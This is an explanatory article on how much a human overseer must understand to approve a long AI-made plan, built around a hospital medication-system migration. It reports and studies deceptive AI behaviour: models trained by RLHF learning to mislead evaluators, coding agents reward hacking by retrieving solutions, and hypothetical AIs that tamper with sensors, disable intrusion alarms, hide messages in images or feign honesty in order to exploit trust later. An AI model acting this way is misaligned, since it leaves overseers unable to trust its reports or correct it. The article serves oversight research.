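# How much an overseer must understand to approve a complex AI plan, and whether that scales

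## What does it mean to approve a plan made by an AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what AI systems do and can stop or correct them. One common form is approval, in which an AI system proposes an action and takes it only after a person agrees. The proposal may be a single computer command, or it may be a software project or a programme of experiments with hundreds of steps, too long or too technical for the person to follow in full. Researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, ask what the person must understand for their approval to be an effective safeguard, and whether other AI systems can help.

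People at AI companies already routinely approve work led by AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. By Anthropic's definition, an AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that this definition doesn't require the human to understand the work. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Whether that is fair depends on how much the human must understand to approve the work, which is not obvious.

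### The overseer, the plan and two kinds of approval

The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, who decides whether an AI's plan may go ahead. A plan is a set of linked steps that an AI proposes to carry out, with the reasons and expected results it gives for them. The links matter because a series of individually permitted operations can produce an impermissible result, as Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI systems that operate software and machines. So an overseer who has approved every step may not have judged the plan as a whole.

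Suppose a hospital wants to replace its medication-ordering system over one weekend. An AI proposes a 400-step plan and gives a reason and an expected result for each step. The steps include exporting the active prescriptions, matching each drug to its entry in the new catalogue, converting the dose units, testing the link to the dispensing cabinets, and switching off the old system. A manager who is neither a programmer nor a pharmacist must approve the plan by Friday evening. At two minutes a step, reading it would take her more than thirteen hours, and she might still not notice that step 212 changes a child's dose from milligrams per kilogram of body weight to a flat dose in milligrams.

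An overseer's approval of a plan is informed if she would have withheld it had the plan been bad in a way that matters to her. It is nominal if she gave it without the understanding needed to tell a good plan from a bad one. A good outcome doesn't show which kind of approval she gave, because a good plan turns out just as well under either.

A little probability makes the distinction more exact. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a plan is bad, once the overseer has approved it, are

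odds(bad, given approval) = odds(bad) × P(approve if bad) / P(approve if good).

If the manager would approve a bad plan as readily as a good one, the fraction equals 1 and her signature gives no information about whether the plan is good. The fraction approaches 0 as she gets more reliable at stopping bad plans while still passing good ones. Real approvals fall between these values, so "informed" and "nominal" are best read as the two ends of a scale.

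### Making, evaluating and understanding

The AI has made the plan, which has 400 steps in an order it predicts will work. The manager has to evaluate the plan, which means deciding whether it is good enough to go ahead. Understanding why it works is a further task, which would include knowing why the dose units have to change before the dispensing cabinets come online and what would happen if the order were reversed.

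Evaluation sometimes needs very little of that understanding. In the discussion under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on an AI safety forum, one commenter gives the example of an AI that finds its way through a maze. People can judge the route by where it ends and how long it took, without an explanation of each turn. In other cases, the result comes too late to help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gives the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go. The move's value may become clear only many turns later. The manager's situation is closer to the Go example than to the maze, because she won't see the result she cares about until Monday, when patients are already in the beds.

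Still, she has an advantage, because evaluating something is often easier than making it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), drawing partly on computer science. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class called NP, but most computer scientists believe that many of these problems have no quick method of finding a solution. Leike also points out that people who could never build a smartphone can compare smartphones competently, and he cites academic review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

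These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it cannot show that hospital migrations are among them. The 77% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree about 62% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Both committees may also miss the same flaw, so their agreement does not show that they were right. The examples still support the modest claim that people can often judge work they could not have produced, which is enough to make oversight of a more skilled system conceivable.

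The advantage can disappear when somebody may have hidden a flaw on purpose. Leike himself grants that if overseers suspect AI-written code contains a trojan, a concealed piece of harmful behaviour, they cannot simply run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. A programmer writing the code can keep to constructions she knows are safe, but a reviewer of someone else's code has to rule out misbehaviour on every possible input, because a saboteur needs only one that works. By Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, though, and a reviewer may refuse any code too tangled to check.

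The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's AI models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software by themselves), reliably checking a solution has become harder than producing one, even without sabotage. The team says this is partly because any check only approximates what people want, and people often cannot say in full what they want until something violates it. The hospital manager might not realize she wants bilingual medicine labels until the new system stops printing them.

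### Approval when an AI acts

Approval matters in two settings. One is deployment, or ordinary use, where approval means letting an AI agent proceed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, where people who have clicked through enough requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Zhu and Cai add that a request can be too technical for the person who receives it, or can come after the decision that mattered.

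Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and little can be inferred from the approval rate alone. Anthropic therefore ran a nearly direct test of whether approval was informed. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

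In the formula above, P(approve if bad) was 0.864. Even if the testers approved every harmless command, their approval lowered the odds of danger by only about 14%, so it was close to nominal. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. The testers' figure may be unfairly low, because Anthropic was arguing for replacing the approval requests with that classifier and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The decline over a session is harder to explain by these factors.

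By contrast, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. This is some evidence that people engage with a plan more than with a stream of single commands. But users may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way. The 39% also comes from ordinary use, where nobody planted dangerous plans to test whether users would stop them, so it doesn't show how many bad plans get through. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that an organisation depends on), such as the hospital's weekend change.

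### Approval when an AI learns

The other setting is training, where human judgements shape how an AI system behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Outputs of the kind that win approval become more common, whether or not they deserve it. Wrongly approving a plan in training therefore makes more such plans likely, whereas the same mistake in deployment lets one bad plan through.

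This makes reward hacking possible, where a model gets a high score from the overseer or grader without doing what was wanted. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for it in human judgements in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF or a close imitation of it, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, people approved the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the answers were correct about as often as before.

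The evaluators had also become easier to fool. On the reading task, when the reward model had been trained on judgements of the same kind of question, they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. Wen and colleagues did not set out to train the models to deceive. The models were weak by 2026 standards and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over, although managers with deadlines also have limited time.

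Developers can avoid human raters where a program can check the work, for instance by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes this as the usual signal for training on code, but notes that tests cover only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a model's code can pass them and still be wrong on the rest. Automatic checks are also open to reward hacking. The Qwen Team found that in about 4% of attempts its agent retrieved existing solution material instead of solving the problem itself. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, against 60% overall. Monitoring the agent's behaviour and screening out badly specified tasks cut such hacked successes from 28.6% to 0.6% across three sets of software problems. The hospital could rehearse parts of its move on a copy of its data, but no ready-made test covers the whole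 weekend, so someone still has to judge the plan.

### Keeping supervision accurate

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors, usually by giving the supervisors AI help. It also refers to the problem itself, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Shah and colleagues aim for supervision as good as it would be if the human understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. This is close to what the researcher Paul Christiano calls informed oversight, in which the overseer knows whatever the AI knows about how good its proposed action is.

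Overseers can lack time as well as ability. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central case is one where people could understand any single action if they spent long enough on it, but there are too many actions to spend that long on each. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers well before its difficulty does. If the manager lacks only time, an assistant that directs her to the twenty steps most likely to hurt someone may be enough. If she could not recognise a dosing error even after a month of study, the assistant must also explain the error in terms she can check.

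Such help rests on the hope that confirming a problem is easier than finding it. In a talk titled *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a codebase written by a language model. A person will miss many of its bugs, but can more easily judge whether something is a bug after a second model points it out. Another proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge.

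These methods are hard to test because, in the cases that matter most, nobody can tell whether the overseer was right. Sandwiching, an experimental design that goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), avoids this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts supervise the model using the technique under study, without expert input, until they are satisfied with the result. Experts then check it. Bowman and colleagues give the example of whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a textbook.

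Bowman and colleagues' own first experiment was much simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. People with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. There were only five people per task. They excluded one person from each group for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert, and used answer keys in place of experts.

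*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a later version that is closer to the hospital case. The non-expert is a user who cannot fully state what she wants from a piece of software or reliably verify the result, and the model drafts the requirements document for it. For the medication system, a sandwiching experiment might give managers a mix of sound and subtly broken migration plans, let them decide with AI help, and have pharmacists and programmers mark the decisions afterwards. Success would show that the help brings a layperson close to expert judgement. The experiment cannot check whether the help would still work on a plan that the pharmacists and programmers could not judge either, so that would have to be inferred.

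How much must the manager understand about the 400 steps before her approval counts as informed? And if the next plan has 4,000 steps and comes from a more capable system, would any kind of help let her understand enough of it?

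## Must the overseer know everything the AI knows?

The most demanding answer to the manager's first question comes from Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2016, he wrote about what he called informed oversight and adequate oversight, asking what an overseer must know before her rewards can steer an AI. In his account, she must know anything bad that the AI knows about a plan, because otherwise it can get more reward by offering her plans that only look good.

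Here, an AI knows a fact, roughly, if its choices depend on that fact, even if it couldn't put the fact into words. The AI knows that step 212 changes the children's doses if it would have written the hospital's plan differently had that step left them alone. By Christiano's standard, the manager must then know about the change too.

### When the reward points the wrong way

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a 2016 entry in an online encyclopedia partly about AI alignment, states the problem formally. An agent A chooses an action y. An overseer B, who cares about the action's true value U(y), looks at y and gives A a reward B(y). A tries to maximise its reward, and B wants the reward to make A do its best to maximise U(y).

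B succeeds if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A cannot predict in which direction the estimate is wrong. If E_A is A's expectation given everything it knows, the condition is

E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every action y open to A.

The action that A expects to earn the most reward is then also the action that A expects to have the most value.

Suppose the manager scores migration plans out of 100. She correctly gives a careful plan 80, but she gives a faster plan 85 because she doesn't notice that it mishandles the dose units and is really worth 10. If the AI hasn't noticed the error either, it proposes the faster plan by honest mistake, but it proposes the same plan even if it has noticed, because that plan scores higher. The argument is about training, but it also applies to a single approval on a Friday evening if the AI learned to plan by getting approvals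 like this one.

The overseer doesn't have to be right about everything. A manager can badly misjudge how long a switchover will take without harming the AI's incentives, as long as the AI can't tell that she is wrong. But an error that the AI can find and use would harm them.

### Four puzzles

Arbital illustrates the problem with puzzles in which it is easy to produce an answer and hard to check one. In one of them, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and B wants the filled cells to belong to some complete solution. A solves the grid and hands over a third of the cells. B may be the better solver, but if the grid has many solutions, most of those that B finds won't match A's cells, and a mismatch proves nothing. (A newspaper Sudoku has only one solution, so there B could solve it and compare.)

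Another puzzle uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. SHA-256, a standard example, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. B wants a string that comes from a short input beginning with 111. A can pick such an input and give B the resulting string, but to B it looks like any other string.

In both of these puzzles, A can prove its answer by showing its work. B can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute, or run the input through SHA-256 and see whether the hash matches. B therefore only has to reward A for including the proof.

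That doesn't work when B wants pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the pixels. B can't tell the clean pictures from the others, so it has to reward A for both or for neither. A could prove that a picture contains a message by showing how to extract it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none.

The remaining puzzle is a cleaner version of the cat pictures. B now wants a string that does *not* come from any short input beginning with 111. A only has to pick a string at random. If "short" means at most 64 bits, fewer than 2⁶⁵ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are bad, so a random one is almost certainly fine. But a string that A computed from a forbidden input looks just as random. B could insist that A use a provably random procedure, which would solve this puzzle but not many others, because a plan for something like a hospital migration can't be chosen at random.

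A commenter on the Arbital page points out that realistic cases have many arguments on both sides, and that the difficulty is getting the AI to reveal the arguments against its own proposal. The hospital plan is mostly like the cat pictures, because one dangerous step is enough to reject it, but it is safe only if all 400 steps and the ways they interact are safe.

### Why intelligence and shared data are not enough

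A more intelligent overseer doesn't solve the problem. In Arbital's version, overseer B is already more intelligent than A, but A may still have thoughts while choosing its action that B never has.

In Christiano's plagiarism case, B asks A for an original critical essay and lets it use a library. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, describes the library as so large that B can look at only a small fraction of the books while marking the essay. A may be a mediocre critic, but if it copies a good essay from one of the books, B will admire the result. However clever B is, B won't know which book to check.

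Christiano also considered an AI that produces art. If it keeps other artists' pictures in an external memory, the overseer can check which ones it looked at. The overseer has no such record if the AI has memorised the pictures in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In these cases the overseer lacks information that the AI has. Christiano's later account of the problem adds a case in which she sees everything the AI sees. An AI defends a computer system against attackers, and the overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network. She learns almost nothing from them, because a harmless-looking sequence can cause a lot of trouble. If she rewards the AI whenever she finds no sign of an attack, it will look for actions after which she finds none, such as disabling whatever would have alerted her.

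The overseer can't learn everything the AI knows just by studying its training data. Training adjusts the AI over a very large number of examples, and the AI picks up regularities that help it choose well. The overseer can look at the same examples, but she may not find the same regularities. The manager could consult both drug catalogues and still miss what an AI has learned from thousands of earlier migrations.

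### Which facts does the overseer need?

One remedy is to let B inspect A's thinking as well as its action. B would then have to understand something about how A's mind works, and Arbital's entry expresses hope for a solution that assumes less. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked whether B would have to reverse-engineer the whole model. If so, he argued, training a model under informed oversight would be like programming it by hand with small nudges, and could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning.

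Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know the facts the model knows, but doesn't need a full account of how it works. His example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A fitted line probably contains no knowledge its user lacks, but letting a computer fit it is much easier than working out the coefficients by hand. So people can sometimes benefit from automatic learning while still knowing everything the machine has learned.

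He has also tried to define what it means for one party to be better informed than another. Requiring the overseer's estimate to be more accurate on every question would be hopeless, because even learning something true moves some of a person's other estimates in the wrong direction. His test brings in an observer who hears both parties' estimates of some quantity X. B is better informed than A if, roughly,

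the observer's estimate of X, after hearing both = B's estimate of X

for every such quantity. Suppose the manager puts the chance of a serious dosing error at 1%, while the AI's choices make sense only if it puts the chance at 30%. If a sensible observer who heard both figures would move away from 1%, the manager fails the test. The definition leaves open what counts as a reasonable way to read beliefs off an AI's behaviour, and Christiano calls it preliminary.

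For approval, it would be enough for the manager to pass this test on the questions that bear on whether the plan is good. She doesn't need to know how the AI chose the colour of the drug labels, unless the colours could lead a nurse to pick up the wrong drug. This reduces how much she must understand, but she still needs to know a good deal about the plan to tell which questions matter.

Christiano expects the hardest cases to be methods that work well in practice although nobody can give an argument for why they work. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, for example, reached many of his results by intuition. Someone who had checked a hundred of them against proofs might trust his intuition about a result that nobody could prove. Christiano thinks this is sometimes reasonable, because "this source is right" is a simpler explanation of a good record than "this source is right only when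 I can check". Dai worried that the second explanation might keep a probability of almost 50%, far too high for a system that has to rely on such judgements many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, but he granted that the reasoning fails for a system that tells the truth to earn trust it means to exploit later, since that system would also have a perfect record.

### Can she refuse what she doesn't understand?

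Dai also suggested that the overseer could give a low score to any action whose reasons she can't follow, so that the AI learns to propose actions she understands.

Christiano's objection is partly that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an overseer who refuses them all gives up much of what a capable AI could do for her.

He also doubted that the rule has a clear meaning. Any real action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't, so actions can't be neatly sorted by whether people understand their consequences. The overseer also can't rule out consequences she hasn't thought of. If an action is bad for a reason she doesn't understand, she can't know to mark it down. The manager might understand why step 212 simplifies the new catalogue and approve it for that reason.

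Dai then proposed that the overseer ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve actions with bad side effects, but she makes the same mistake with her own ideas. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work. The exceptions are luck and very powerful searches through possible actions, and he regards such searches as dangerous whoever runs them.

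But people also repeat things because they worked before, as Dai pointed out. Someone with an unreliable intrusion detector might try several ways of protecting a network, find one that happens to fool the detector, and keep using it because the alarms have stopped. Christiano accepted that this kind of reasoning is too useful to give up and that it brings the same risk. The cases differ in how hard someone has searched for actions that will pass. A colleague who brings the manager a plan probably hasn't tried thousands of variants on her to see which ones she would approve. Training an AI on her approvals can do something close to that, so she needs to understand the AI's plan better than she would the same plan from the colleague.

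### Paying for explanations

If the overseer can't find out what the AI knows, perhaps she can reward it for telling her. Christiano raised the idea of having the AI choose an action together with an explanation, and rewarding it based on the overseer's opinion of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This fails when an honest explanation would lower her opinion of the action. The AI can then get more reward by withholding information about a plan that looks good, or by choosing plans because they take a lot of explaining.

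Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposed a fix in which the overseer scores the action before reading its explanation, using what she has learned from earlier explanations. She then rewards the explanation only to the extent that it tells her something new. Suppose she gives 80 points to a migration plan because she doesn't notice the hidden dosing error, and 20 to a clear explanation of the error. The AI earns 100 points by proposing the plan and exposing the error. If it tries the same trick again, it earns almost nothing, because she now recognises the error and has already heard the explanation. Each proposal is a separate episode, so the AI gains nothing by holding an explanation back for later.

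Saunders names several weaknesses in the scheme himself. The AI gets a reward only once for each kind of explanation, which gives it little to learn from. The explanations also have to generalise, so an account of one wrong dose helps only if it lets the overseer recognise the whole class of such errors. The scheme does nothing about deceptive actions that can't be explained in that way.

Most seriously, an AI may be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it well enough for the overseer to follow. During that time, the AI is misaligned and she can't tell. The scheme also doesn't protect against the first use of each trick. That is tolerable in training, where nobody carries out the plan, but not at a hospital that will carry it out on Saturday.

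### Making rare detection count

Saunders's other proposal in effect gives up on finding most of what the AI hides and tries to deter it instead. It rests on an old principle of punishment, which he quotes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham: the less certain a penalty is, the larger it must be. The overseer needs some check that catches a forbidden action with a probability p above zero, however small. If a successful forbidden action earns 1, its expected reward is

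(1 − p) × 1 − p × penalty,

which is negative whenever the penalty is larger than (1 − p)/p.

In the library, B could open one book at random out of a million and compare it with the essay. If A copied from a single book, the chance p of catching it is one in a million, and the penalty must be more than 999,999. A knows whether it copied, so it expects to lose by copying and writes its own essay, even though B would almost never catch it. The same method works in principle for the forbidden SHA-256 strings. B guesses an input at random, checks whether it produces A's string, and sets the penalty high enough to make up for the tiny chance of a hit.

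The method depends on A understanding the reward scheme correctly. An AI that learns only from its own experience might copy a hundred thousand essays without ever being penalized, and so learn that copying is rewarded. B also needs a set of possible checks guaranteed to include one that exposes the offence. A pharmacist who rechecks one random step of the 400 has some chance of finding an error confined to a single step, but may have no chance of finding one that arises only from the combination of steps 90 and 212. Saunders considered a much wider set, every possible string of advice up to some length, and noted that some of those strings might persuade B that safe actions are forbidden.

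Even with good checks, A's incentives become distorted when it is unsure whether it has done anything wrong. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely than one on an obscure blog post to resemble several existing books by accident, so if the penalty is enormous, A will prefer the blog post even if people would much rather read about Shakespeare. A also has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden, which is nearly the opposite of what B wants. Saunders could remove these distortions in theory by assuming that B knows the probability of detection, but he called that assumption unrealistic, and an estimate of the probability only partly helps.

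Both of Saunders's schemes require that the overseer can at some point discover the hidden fact, through an explanation she can follow or a check that might succeed. Neither helps if the AI knows something she could not recognise even if it were shown to her.

### Would a supervising AI keep up with the planner?

Christiano hoped to give the overseer an AI assistant that knows what the planning AI knows. In December 2022 he discussed this in writing with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour was concerned about plans that are both complex and dangerous. Nobody can safely try out such a plan to check the assistant's judgement, so he asked why anyone should trust the assistant on a kind of plan that wasn't in its training data.

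In his example, a human and a supervising AI are good at judging plans that reach up to a day ahead, and the planning AI learns to avoid bad plans of that length. The planner then gains the ability to plan years ahead and recommends a bad long-term plan. The human and the supervising AI approve it because nothing in their experience helps them see what is wrong.

Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan years ahead, given that it had never carried out a plan that long either. He expected that whatever had taught the planner would also help the supervisor. In the simple version he and Alfour discussed, the planner and supervisor are parts of one model, share most of its internal machinery, and learn from the same events. Training rewards the planner for plans that the assisted human rates highly, and the supervisor for answers about plans that the human rates as accurate. Alfour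 suggested that the planner might search the internet for new techniques and try ten of them until one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the same ten results and could use the same technique to understand plans.

Alfour therefore has to name a kind of learning that improves planning without improving the supervisor's answers, and he didn't name one that Christiano accepted. But a supervisor that could use the planner's knowledge may still not do so. Its training rewards answers that people rate as accurate, and people may be unable to tell an accurate answer from a plausible one when a plan reaches years ahead. Christiano said his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers.

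Alfour also worried that the planner would come to rely on tools, stored notes and other systems, until much of the relevant thinking happened outside the model that the two parts share. Christiano called this argument passing the buck. If the first AI is hard to align only because it will become part of a larger one, someone still has to explain why the larger one is hard to align.

An experiment could help decide between Alfour's and Christiano's views. Researchers would train a planner and a supervisor on short plans, then test them on longer ones with flaws that the researchers know about but the human approver can't see. Alfour's worry would be justified if the planner's choices depended on a flaw that the supervisor didn't mention. If the supervisor kept reporting whatever the planner relied on as the plans grew longer, that would support Christiano.

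Christiano and Alfour would probably still disagree about what such a result meant. Christiano thinks researchers can study most failures of this kind in weaker systems before the failures become dangerous, but Alfour doubts that laboratory findings apply to AI systems that learn while acting in the world.

### Getting the AI to say what it knows

A year before that exchange, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had shifted the question from how the overseer can come to know what the AI knows, which is the problem of informed oversight, to how to get the AI to tell her.

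In their example, a model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may well know about the tampering, because it needs that fact to predict what the cameras will show. This knowledge is latent, meaning that it affects the predictions without appearing in them.

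The obvious approach, training the model on questions people can already answer, would reward two different habits equally. The model could report what it knows, or it could predict what a person would conclude from the camera pictures and say that instead. The answers differ only when the pictures mislead people, and in those cases people will tend to mark the wrong answer as correct. This is the same problem as with Ramanujan's intuition, since a record of right answers on checkable questions doesn't show which habit the model has learned.

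If someone solved this problem, the manager could approve the hospital's plan while understanding much less of it herself. She could ask whether the migration changes any child's dose, and the answer would draw on the knowledge the AI used to write step 212. If she could also ask what the AI knows about the plan that would make her reject it, she would not need to think of the dose question herself.

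## What kinds of understanding could be enough?

The manager won't have such a system to answer her questions on Friday evening, so she has to approve or reject the plan while knowing less about it than the AI does. People often make decisions this way, as when patients consent to operations they couldn't perform or company directors approve projects they couldn't design. The manager might be able to predict what the plan will do, challenge the reasons the AI gives for it, or rely on somebody who understands it. Each of these requires less understanding from her than informed oversight does, but each would lead her to approve some bad plans.

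### Predicting what the plan will do

Voters have a similar problem. Many can't answer simple survey questions about politics. The political scientists Lupia and McCubbins argue in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that a reasoned choice doesn't require full information, only the ability to predict accurately what the choice will bring about. They therefore reject critics' long-standing claim that poor survey answers prove voters can't choose well. A Newswise report on the book (1998) describes a voter who relies on a few recollections and ten minutes with a sample ballot the evening before. That could be enough, if it lets her predict what she would get from each candidate.

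By this standard, the manager can ignore most of the 400 steps. She cares about perhaps a dozen results, such as whether each patient gets the right drug at the right dose and whether the dispensing cabinets open on Monday. She doesn't need to know how the AI exports the old prescriptions. A plan of 4,000 steps might have the same dozen results, so a longer plan doesn't necessarily give her more to predict, although each prediction may get harder.

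But a good record of predictions isn't enough, because a manager who predicts success every time will usually be right if most plans are good. Her prediction has to change when the plan changes in a way that affects the result. She should expect wrong doses if step 212 is in the plan and correct ones if it isn't. If she only repeats the expected results the AI wrote beside each step, she will predict the same thing in both cases.

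A rehearsal would give her a better basis for her decision. The hospital could run last month's prescriptions for children through the conversion on a copy of its data, then list the doses before and after. Step 212 would show up as a column of changed doses, which she could notice without knowing how the conversion works.

She would still miss any result that nobody thought to look at, and any fault that appears only later, for instance if the new system stops warning about dangerous drug combinations after its first catalogue update in March. She also can't tell on Friday whether her predictions are accurate, so she can't tell whether she has the understanding that Lupia and McCubbins's condition requires.

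### Challenging the reasons

She could also examine the AI's reasons. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) starts from the fact that people use language both to inform others and to get them to act. Suppose the AI's summary of step 212 reads "converted dose units to match the new catalogue". She can't tell from that sentence whether the AI is truthfully explaining why it chose the step or chose the wording to avoid further questions.

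The difference has to come from the record around the sentence. Lumbroso calls a reason legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the AI does. He proposes that every consequential choice in a delegated task should come with the condition under which it would have been different, in a form that a third party can test. Without such a condition, he argues, nobody can tell the choice from a rubber stamp, an approval that would have been given whatever the content. His format records the options, the recommendation, the reason for it, the confidence in it, and the condition that would reverse it.

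The record for step 212 might show that the AI considered keeping doses per kilogram but chose flat doses because the new catalogue has a single dose field. It might also include an instruction to reverse the choice if the hospital prescribes any drug to children by weight. The manager isn't a pharmacist, but she can phone the children's ward and ask. The staff there tell her they prescribe dozens of drugs that way, so she rejects the step.

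People and AI systems can easily get the last part wrong. When Lumbroso checked ten reversal conditions from his own work, all ten described what would happen if the choice was wrong instead of what would show that it was wrong. A manager who reads "If this is wrong, we lose a week" still doesn't know what to ask the ward about.

An AI that has learned to win approval could also write a sensible condition that had no bearing on its choice. Lumbroso's reconstruction test is meant to detect this. First, a second reader, human or AI, who took no part in the task sees only the record and a description of some change to the task. The reader predicts whether the AI's choice would stay the same or switch, and says what in the record supports the prediction. Then someone gives the same version of the model the original instructions afresh, once unchanged and once with the change, without showing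 it the record, and compares what it does with the reader's prediction.

At the hospital, the change could be adding a field for the patient's weight to the new catalogue. A reader of the record would then predict that the AI keeps the doses per kilogram. If the AI still chooses flat doses, the single dose field may not have been its real reason. Lumbroso treats such a mismatch only as a reason to investigate, because the model might also vary from run to run or lack some context it had the first time. He also includes changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new colour scheme. If the AI's choice changes with the colours, it may depend on something the record left out.

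The test changes a fact and checks whether the AI's choice changes with it, which fits Christiano's idea that an AI knows a fact if its choices depend on it. But somebody has to think of the fact to change, which was the manager's original difficulty with step 212. A choice can also pass the test and still be dangerous. The AI might reliably choose flat doses whenever the catalogue has one dose field, which would match its record, and some children would get the wrong amount.

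Lumbroso hasn't run the test on any case. His favourable examples come from his own projects, and he calls them illustrations. He concedes that an experienced person working with a capable model might have got the same results without his method. In one project, he had AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language he never needed to read. He could verify that the application did what he wanted. He could also read and question the reasons for the programming choices, but he would have needed someone else to verify them.

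A public record from a software tool he maintains shows the same division of labour. A draft recommended changing one of the tool's default settings to "off". A collaborator looked at the code and found that the setting had been off since 2022, and the recommendation was withdrawn. The draft gave its grounds, so the collaborator had something specific to check, but checking it required being able to read the code.

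### Relying on someone who understands

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that relying on an expert can be fully rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim because they have good reasons to think an expert does, even if they have never looked at the expert's evidence, couldn't assess it, and might not understand it. If this evidence about the expert didn't count, Hardwig says, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, including his own belief in relativity, whose mathematics he cannot follow.

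Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Equipping the experiment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about another 50. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper came about. He concludes that either a person can know a result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows the result.

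In a hospital migration, the chief pharmacist would normally examine the steps that touch doses, a programmer would examine the data transfers, and the manager would rely on both. Hardwig would advise the manager against reading up on children's dosing and then deciding for herself, because her half-informed judgement would be worse than the pharmacist's. She can raise an objection, but somebody with the pharmacist's training has to decide whether it is a good one. This limits how much Lumbroso's contestable reasons can help her. She can use them to work out which question to ask the ward, but she still has to trust the answer.

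The pharmacist would probably catch the fault in step 212, but she might miss one that also depends on step 90 if only the programmer reviews that step. Hardwig also points out that a chain of reliance has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the pharmacist signs because the programmer seemed satisfied, and the programmer signs because the pharmacist did, the manager has two expert signatures even though nobody has examined the doses.

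Hardwig's account doesn't rule out treating the AI itself as the expert, since he counts people as experts because of sustained and relevant inquiry, and doesn't require them to be right every time. But he also lists good reasons for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the arguments directly. An AI trained on human approval has something like an interest in the outcome, and a second AI trained the same way may share it.

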